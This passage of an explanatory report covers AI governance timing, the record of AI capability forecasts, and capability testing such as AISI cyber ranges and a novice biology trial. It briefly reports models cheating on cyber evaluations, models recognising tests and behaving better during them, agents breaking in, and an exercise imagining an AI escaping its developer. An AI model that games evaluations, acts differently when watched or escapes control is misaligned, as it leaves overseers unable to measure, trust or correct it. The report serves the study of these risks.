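If the loss is large enough, acting immediately is best, provided the action works. If the probability is very small, even the study is a waste of money. Acting now loses its advantage if early rules often fit the wrong technology, as people who prefer to wait fear. The study is worth its cost of 1 only if it raises *q* by more than about 0.11, which a committee would not achieve by writing reports that nobody uses.

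The example also assumes that people who wait never act on a false alarm. If they imposed controls needlessly, at a loss of 10, in a fifth of the cases in which there was no danger, the average loss from study would rise by 1.8 to 5.6, slightly more than the loss from acting now. Finally, the example treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which is hard to accept if the larger loss includes human extinction.

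### What affects the chance of later control

To control a danger after waiting, people have to notice it, agree to act and still be able to do so. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of control, *q*, is only about 0.51, which is too low to justify waiting in the original example. So someone can be fairly optimistic about every step and still have reason to act early.

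Danger is easiest to notice when small failures come before large ones. Airlines record many minor faults and learn from them how to prevent crashes. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents could be useful in the same way, since they showed what such systems may do and the harm could still be repaired. But such warnings become less reliable if models learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Companies may also keep warnings to themselves.

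Dependence mostly affects the last step. Weizenbaum described military systems that people could neither understand nor give up, and Collingridge studied how this happens with technologies in general. A hospital that finds a fault in its AI system can switch it off only if the staff still know how to do the work without it. Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available would help even if nobody had predicted the fault.

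Competition makes it harder to agree. Genus and Stirling explain that rival companies or countries can become so sure of one future that they stop looking at other possibilities and compete only to reach it first. Each may also believe that if it pauses, another will take its place. An agreement between rivals could reduce this pressure, but each would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

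The effect of a few companies controlling the technology is less clear. A government can inspect five laboratories more easily than five thousand, which is one reason people managed to control nuclear power. But those laboratories may also employ most of the people who understand the danger, and when one expert or company dominates a subject, others may not be able to correct its errors. Genus and Stirling recall that Collingridge named this problem after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Concentration therefore helps control more than it helps knowledge, unless outsiders can access the systems and publish what they find.

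### Gradual and abrupt arrival

Speed affects all three steps. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, but *q* depends more on how long people have between the first clear warning and the loss of control. A machine that arrived in the next century after a month of sudden progress could leave them less time than one that arrived within ten years through small improvements.

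If AI arrives gradually, weaker systems will probably fail in smaller ways first, and people can use each failure to prepare for the next. If it arrives abruptly, the first serious failure may involve a system they can't stop. The main reason to expect an abrupt arrival is still Good's argument that machines will help to improve machines.

AI systems have begun to help improve AI systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had made one of the basic calculations used in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This shortened the whole training run by only 1 per cent, because the calculation was just one part of the work.

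The same arithmetic limits larger gains. Suppose AI speeds up tenfold the work that takes four-fifths of a research project's time, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project will then take 28 per cent as long, so research will go about 3.6 times as fast. The slow part might be a training run that takes months, or a decision that people are unwilling to leave to a machine.

The study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence of acceleration, because the agents overtook the best human ideas within hours. But the agents worked on small models and got their results quickly. An agent testing a new way of training the largest models would have to wait much longer for results. Correcting faults in a model's behaviour also differs from making the model more capable.

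People can be poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. In early 2026 METR thought that improved tools were probably saving programmers time, but had trouble measuring how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Although the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up research today, it does show why a company should measure the speed of its research instead of asking its staff.

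Even a large speed-up in research need not lead to an explosion, because later improvements may be harder. Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months and each one doubles the speed of research. If all are equally hard, the second will take six months, the third three months, and so on, an explosion in which any number of improvements will fit into two years. If each is twice as hard as the last, every one will take twelve months, and progress will not accelerate. If each is three times as hard, they will take twelve months, then eighteen, then 27, and progress will slow.

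The studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the speed of particular tasks, but they don't measure how quickly the problems are getting harder. They make it reasonable to expect some acceleration but leave open whether it will last. The possibility of acceleration is still a reason to doubt that *q* is as high as the case for waiting requires, because even a few years of much faster research could leave institutions behind. Governments could watch whether successive improvements of similar size take less and less time, which would be a sign that progress was becoming abrupt. However, only the companies might have the records needed to see this.

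### Anticipatory governance

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, argues that people can prepare for a technology even if nobody can foresee how it will develop. He has developed an approach called anticipatory governance, meaning a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while people still can. Unlike the anticipatory control that Good proposed in 1962, it does not begin by choosing a particular safeguard for a particular machine.

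The approach has three main parts. Foresight means working through several plausible futures without picking the right one. Engagement means discussing them with the public as well as with experts. Integration means bringing social scientists and others into the laboratory, so that what they learn can influence research before it is finished. In 2002 Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed a form of technology assessment that would run alongside research in this way. Michie had wanted much the same for his study of machine intelligence, though they did not necessarily take the idea from him.

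Officials could rehearse their response to an AI system escaping from its developer, just as firefighters train without knowing which house will burn. They might find that they had no legal power to enter the building, or that nobody knew whom to call. They could fix such problems even if the real emergency turned out to be quite different. In the invented example, this kind of study might raise *q* without a forecast. It also answers part of Collingridge's dilemma, because people can learn their institutions' weaknesses before they know much about the technology.

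Such an exercise will not reveal every danger. People imagining the future of the car in 1908 might have prepared for dust and accidents but still missed the danger of lead in petrol. They would also have needed the monitoring and alternatives that Collingridge recommended.

The practical objection is more serious. Genus and Stirling report that public engagement has often remained marginal, with the important commitments made elsewhere and sometimes earlier. They also criticize Collingridge for wanting the people affected by a technology to have a say without explaining how to identify them or give them power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance as their supporters hoped, and have often become matters of procedure.

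Guston's approach tries to avoid this by working inside the laboratory, but an AI company can invite a social scientist in, listen and change nothing. An exercise is more likely to improve the chance of control if it gives a particular official the authority to halt a dangerous project and access to the company's results while the project is under way.

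## How well machine capabilities have been forecast

An official with the power to halt a dangerous AI project still needs some idea of what to look for and how long there is to prepare. Those who wanted to start early, including Good and Michie, therefore depended on forecasts. The forecasts did not have to be exact, but people had to be able to use them to decide whether to begin now and where to direct the effort.

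By 2018, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knew of about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The paper also counts 19 surveys on the question, the first published in 1972.

### Michie's poll

Michie reported estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. They also estimated when the field would produce significant industrial spin-off, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when the study of the brain would contribute to it.

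AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers to the first question as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. It also says that almost everyone expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with about a third of them choosing 20. On either reading, experts disagreed about whether it would arrive during their careers.

Nobody had human-level AI in 1992, 20 years after the 1972 forecasts. In 2022, after 50 years, the best language models wrote fluently but still failed at many things that any adult can do. The people who answered "more than 50 years" did best, though their answer covered any later date as well as never.

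Most of Michie's respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

The poll shows that worry about a takeover was not confined to Good, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself. Michie did not say how the 67 respondents were chosen, how many others declined, or how many skipped the question about a takeover. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, and that Firschein and colleagues seem to have published the same data. Even if the 67 had been a random sample, a result of one third would have had a margin of error of about eleven percentage points. "Substantial" could also mean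 a 5 per cent chance to one person and 40 per cent to another.

Michie himself claimed very little for the poll, and wrote that an objective basis for prediction "is lacking at present".

### How a Delphi study works

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to try to collect opinions more carefully. Its *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the method to look several decades ahead.

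The organisers choose a panel of experts and send them all the same questions. The experts answer separately and anonymously, so that nobody defers to a famous or forceful colleague. The organisers then send back the median answer and the range around it, often with the reasons people gave. Each expert can then revise or defend their answer. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the final median and how much disagreement remains.

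Suppose five experts expect a product in 1978, 1980, 1982, 1990 and 2005. The median is 1982. The expert who said 2005 might explain that no machine can yet tell where one spoken word ends and the next begins, and the others might then choose later dates. Or he might change his answer to 1990 only because the others disagree with him. The answers converge in both cases, but the panel learns something only in the first.

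In RAND's experiments with the method, anonymous feedback improved a group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. The average error was larger when the first answers were further apart. If the same holds for forecasts, the wide spread in Michie's poll suggests a large error. But RAND's experimenters asked questions whose answers they could look up. Feedback can help a group pool what its members already know, but it is much less clear that it helps when none of them knows the answer.

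The record of early Delphi forecasts is mixed. Gordon and Helmer's panel was broadly right about artificial organs, synthetic proteins and mood-altering drugs, but wrong about fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions with hindsight. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

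### Intelligent products by 1985

Firschein and colleagues described their Delphi study of AI to engineers in "Intelligent machines are on the way" (IEEE Spectrum, 1974). Their panel of 41 AI experts answered three rounds of questions about a list of future products. The researchers had first tested a draft of the questionnaire on colleagues and Delphi specialists, then revised it.

The researchers reported several problems with their study. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, which most could hardly spare. Some disagreed with the approach and answered half-heartedly. The researchers had also asked participants to rate their own expertise, so that they could give the real experts more weight. But real experts tended to be modest and novices were not, so most people rated themselves "moderately expert".

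A parallel workshop of engineers in San Francisco imagined advising a company on its first line of AI products. They agreed that all the products shown in the article were feasible and would probably be available within fifteen years, by 1989. The table compares the expected prototype dates for five of them with what happened.

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police forces searched fingerprints by computer by the mid-1980s; face recognition came close to human accuracy around 2014 |
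| Factory robot that sees and handles parts | About 1980 | General Motors had camera-guided robots picking up castings by the early 1980s |
| Automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 | In 1979 a program called MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, but doctors had to type in the data |
| Game player that can learn any new game as a person would | By 1980 | In 2017 AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi, given only the rules |
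| Typewriter that takes normal speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation of continuous speech went on sale in 1997; programs approached professional transcribers on recorded conversations around 2017 |

The panel's forecasts were fairly good for machines that could work in a narrow, prepared setting, such as a camera above a conveyor belt. They were about thirty years too early for machines that needed general knowledge or had to learn something new for themselves. The word "prototype" is open to interpretation. A 1986 dictation machine that needed a pause after every word could be called a prototype, but it would not have met the article's description, which specified normal speed.

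The panel was surprisingly hopeful about speech, given how well Firschein and colleagues explained why it was hard. A listener has to know a language to hear where its words begin and end. A listener may also need to know about cars, toys, driveways and blame to work out what "it" means from one phrase to the next. They wrote that nobody had a satisfactory way to give a computer this knowledge. They also knew that people tend to expect too much of the near future and too little of the distant future. Evidently, knowing about the obstacles and this bias did not enable anyone to work out how many years to add to the forecasts.

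Hardware was easier to forecast than speech understanding, because forecasters in 1973 could project chip speeds from years of steady progress but had no comparable record for speech. Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a law firm's blog post about the 1973 paper, reports a forecast that by 1998 a single chip costing about a dollar would carry out 20 million instructions a second. The post calls this close, but compares only the speed. Desktop processors passed that speed around 1990, though they cost hundreds of dollars.

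According to Aird & Berlis, the 1973 paper also listed automated identification, mobile robots, computer psychiatry and household robots among the products that might endanger society. IEEE Spectrum also reports fears that governments would use identification systems to watch people, that secretaries would lose their jobs, and that people would have less contact with one another if machines supplied conversation and companionship. These worries have held up better than the forecast dates. Someone who took them seriously in 1974 could have started work on a privacy law without needing to know whether face recognition would arrive in 1979 or 2014.

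### Surveys since 2016

Later surveys have used larger samples and stated what they mean by human-level AI, but their answers still depend heavily on the wording.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a late-2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task, or almost every task, that humans can do now. In aggregate, they thought there was a 50 per cent chance of this by 2060. Among those who had also answered a similar survey in 2016, the combined estimate moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people took both surveys that the change may have been due to chance.

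Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047. When researchers were asked the same question a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the combined estimate put that date at 2060.

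Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of surgeons and priests, and "task" of things they had already seen computers do. Whatever the reason, the respondents cannot have had a settled estimate that both questions measured.

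Grace and her colleagues also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a fixed year. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project and lists among its contributors Arvind Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, who is known for testing the accuracy of forecasters.

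"Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports forecasts by the Institute's panel of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

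Readers can easily overlook the condition that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives that an 80 per cent chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens, thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which they think AGI more likely than not must be later.

| Survey | What has to exist | Date of the median or 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 1972 | A computing system with adult human intelligence | Answers divided between 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
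| Survey of 2019 | Machines that can do almost every human task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, occupations | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

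A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. The same panel estimated the chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 per cent or less and another quarter at 81 per cent or more. Although researchers now ask better questions than in 1972, experts' answers still vary almost as widely.

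### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

A measured trend comes closer than a survey to the objective basis Michie wanted. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled human.

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, which range from a few seconds' work to many hours. It has skilled people do most of them and records how long they take, and it estimates the rest. It then has an AI system attempt every task several times and notes how often it succeeds. Systems usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

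chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1. The system then has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, and at least an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the system can reliably do an hour of a person's work, and it does not measure how long the system itself takes.

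METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. METR also calculated that the horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023, and every 89 days across those since 2024.

The choice of period makes a large difference to the forecast. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or five doublings from the horizon of Opus 4.5. The horizon would reach a month early in 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, but not until the summer of 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. A forecaster who uses only recent models may detect a real acceleration or mistake a lucky year for one, and cannot tell which from the curve alone.

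So far, forecasts based on the longer period have been less accurate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Other estimates of the recent doubling time are a little longer than METR's 89 days. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 4.2 months, using the horizon for 80 per cent success.

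The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 hours to 98. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. Paying skilled people to spend a week on a task just to time them is expensive. When a system succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, its estimated success rate falls to 50 per cent only at lengths beyond those METR has tested. The estimate then depends on a handful of failures, and one faulty task among them can move it by hours.

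In May 2026 METR said it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. It listed Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, and in June it warned that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR would need longer tasks to find out whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down.

The tasks METR uses to measure the trend have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which much human work lacks. A system that can write well-specified software that would take a person a month may still be unable to run a small shop. The trend is a more objective basis for forecasting than anything Michie had, but it measures a narrower capability than the one his respondents were trying to date.

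### Early optimism and recent caution

The common claim that AI forecasters are always too optimistic is largely fair for the early decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the time of the Lighthill report, according to an article from *Science* in the SIGART Newsletter, the field had moved past this "excess optimism", though people still judged it by the old promises.

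Muehlhauser (2016), who had posted the timeline as lukeprog, examined whether this history should change what people expect today. He thought that hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers had exaggerated how much there was by quoting the boldest predictions. The 1972 poll supports him, because even during that peak a good part of the field expected human-level AI to take half a century or more.

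More recent forecasts of AI performance on particular tests have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The best system at the time solved 6.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. They came close on a test of recognising actions in video. On the last test, which measured whether a system could still recognise images altered to fool it, they expected 70.4 per cent and the result was 66.6.

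The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in AI had given 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. In 2026 the Institute wrote that recent results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

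The two kinds of error are largely compatible because the forecasts were about different things. Simon was predicting general ability, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting scores on existing tests, which researchers were competing to raise with more money and computing power every year. Once a test exists, people can train systems for it, but they cannot train systems for "any work a man can do" in the same way. The speech typewriter falls between these cases because it was a well-defined product that still needed a great deal of general knowledge.

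In 1965 researchers had to work out how to program each new ability. Since about 2012 they have often been able to improve many abilities at once by training larger networks on more data. Because of this change, forecasters who had learned from the earlier disappointments to expect slow progress would have been wrong.

These errors give more reason to take years off forecasts of benchmark scores than to add years to forecasts of human-level AI. Many benchmark forecasts have come due in a short time, and most of the misses were in the same direction, though the altered images show that this correction can fail. For human-level AI, the record consists mainly of forecasts whose dates have passed. Forecasts that might turn out too late have not come due yet, so the record was bound to look too optimistic. It justifies a wide range of dates but does not show which end is more likely.

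### Dates, capabilities and effects

Forecasts of AI can be about when a machine will arrive, what it will be able to do, or how it will affect society. People often confuse these, and a forecaster who is right about one can still be wrong about the others.

A machine can gain a capability without having the effect people expect from it. In 1979 specialists who did not know which prescriptions came from the program MYCIN rated them at least as highly as those of Stanford's own faculty. Someone who had forecast this capability in 1972 would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect hospitals to rely on such programs soon. No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use, because typing in the data took too long and it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, since machines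 would read scans better within five years. Programs did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on prices, laws, habits and what competitors do. A panel of AI researchers has no special knowledge of these factors. Economists have started to treat the effects as a separate subject for forecasting, as Karger and Kuusela (2026) do in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

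A government planning controls on AI usually needs to know the chance that human-level AI will arrive before the controls are ready, rather than the date it will arrive. If training inspectors and passing the necessary laws would take five years, the relevant figure is the chance that a machine needing such inspection will exist within five years. A median date alone does not give this figure. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2047, 24 years after the survey, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027, only four years after it.

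A machine may need inspecting even if it is not human-level. One that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if it lacks many other human abilities. Useful forecasts therefore address a particular capability, how likely it is to arrive before the safeguard is ready, and whether weaker versions will come first. Whether weaker versions come first affects how much warning people will get, but none of the large surveys of predicted dates measures this.

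The forecasts of the 1970s would have been a poor basis for a detailed timetable. A government that had appointed inspectors for the talking typewriter in 1985 would have done so decades too early. But the experts' disagreement was useful information, because it meant that a responsible government could not have ruled out human-level AI arriving in either 20 years or 100. That uncertainty favors inexpensive preparation that would still be useful if human-level AI arrived late over expensive preparation that would lose its value.

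Firschein and colleagues proposed a review board like those that deal with safety and ethics in medicine, with lawyers and political advisers as well as AI researchers. It would inform the public, recommend laws, set standards and suggest safety guidelines for robots that worked around people. They pointed out that some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure someone. A board could have started with those robots in 1974 and taken on other machines as they appeared, without forecasting when they would arrive. But it would have needed a way to find out what each new machine could do.

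## Whether tests can reveal a capability before it does harm

Today, a review board like the one Firschein and colleagues proposed would probably rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, including anything dangerous. If somebody can check each new machine before its release, nobody has to predict when machines will be able to break into a bank. Testing would also give McCarthy much of what he wanted, since policy could wait for knowledge of real machines. But this works only if the tests detect a dangerous ability while people can still act on the result.

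### From a harm to a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models, often before release. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. Its work on computer attacks illustrates how testers proceed.

Test designers begin with a harm, such as a criminal using a model to take over a company's network. Then they list the abilities the model would need: finding weaknesses, exploiting them, moving from one computer to the next, and keeping to a plan for many hours.

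Next, they build tasks that need these abilities. AISI tests separate skills with short "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model attacks from start to finish, to test whether the model can combine these skills.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, computing power and several attempts. They also often ask the developer to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, because a criminal might get round them or obtain a similar model that has none.

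Testers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance that calls for stronger safeguards. They then judge how much the tasks differ from a real attack and how much better the model might do with more effort. They have no formula for these judgments, so two testers with the same results can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

### What a failed test leaves open

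If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions.

A model may also fail a test by chance. One that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one case in eighteen. Even a hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of 3 per cent, and an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

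How much a failed test should reassure people depends on how good the test is. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it if it did. If the test never gives a false positive, then after a failure

chance that the model has the ability = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has an ability is 0.5, and a test has probability *d* of detecting the ability if the model has it. If *d* is 0.8, a test that does not find the ability lowers the chance that the model has it to about 17 per cent. If *d* is 0.4, the chance falls only to 37.5 per cent, and the testers have learned rather little. They seldom know *d*, because measuring it requires models already known to have the ability.

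A model's successes on tests need checking too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that gets the answer by a forbidden route has not shown that it can solve the problem, though the cheating should itself worry testers. A model may also have seen the answer during training. Even a legitimate success shows only that the model can do the test task, which may be much easier than causing actual harm.

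### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words and code that a language model reads and writes.

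AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May, including some for a newer version of the same Anthropic model.

| Model | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | Averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts |
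| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. A month earlier, AISI had warned that the earlier version's failure on this range did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck among the ordinary office computers.

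The simulated company in AISI's test had weaknesses built into it, and the model started with access to the network. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

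Counting the steps a model completes gives more information than a pass or fail result, but it does not explain why the model stops. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to sustain such a long plan. A developer might fix the second problem with better supporting software, without changing the model.

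GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. In the same July 2026 study, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If a test reveals a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may therefore have only about half a year before people can get the same ability without safeguards. That is long enough to install security updates, but a hospital may take longer to replace its old computers. The estimate is uncertain because no open-weight model had yet matched the large jump made by Mythos Preview.

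### A laboratory trial with novices

A common fear in biology is that a model will help an untrained person make something dangerous. Testing the model alone cannot settle whether it will, because the person has to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

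The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant could complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

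So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group reached the step.

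Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the trial's tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the models may still have made some difference.

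The result is still striking because leading models had been outperforming experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often cannot. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Judging by this trial, a model's score on a written test can overstate how much it would help a novice.

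Even so, developers had replaced the models used in the trial by the time Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026. Anthropic's best model when the trial began was Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in the trial's last few weeks. By publication Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.6, and it has since released several more models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models may give novices fewer wrong sequences but may not improve their manual skills, so it is hard to guess what a repeat of the trial would find.

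A trial like this takes months, and a company cannot speed up cell growth to meet a release date. A government that wanted a trial for every model would always be behind. It could instead give each new model quick written tests and run an occasional trial to find out how well those tests predict what people can do.

### When a test becomes too easy

AISI's collection of short cyber tasks has become too easy for the best models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. In May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

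Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon for them. It therefore kept the limit so that it could compare them with older models, although it knew that this understated what they could do. Keeping conditions the same is necessary for measuring a trend, but a tester who wants to know how dangerous the newest model is should give it everything it can use.

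AISI also built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

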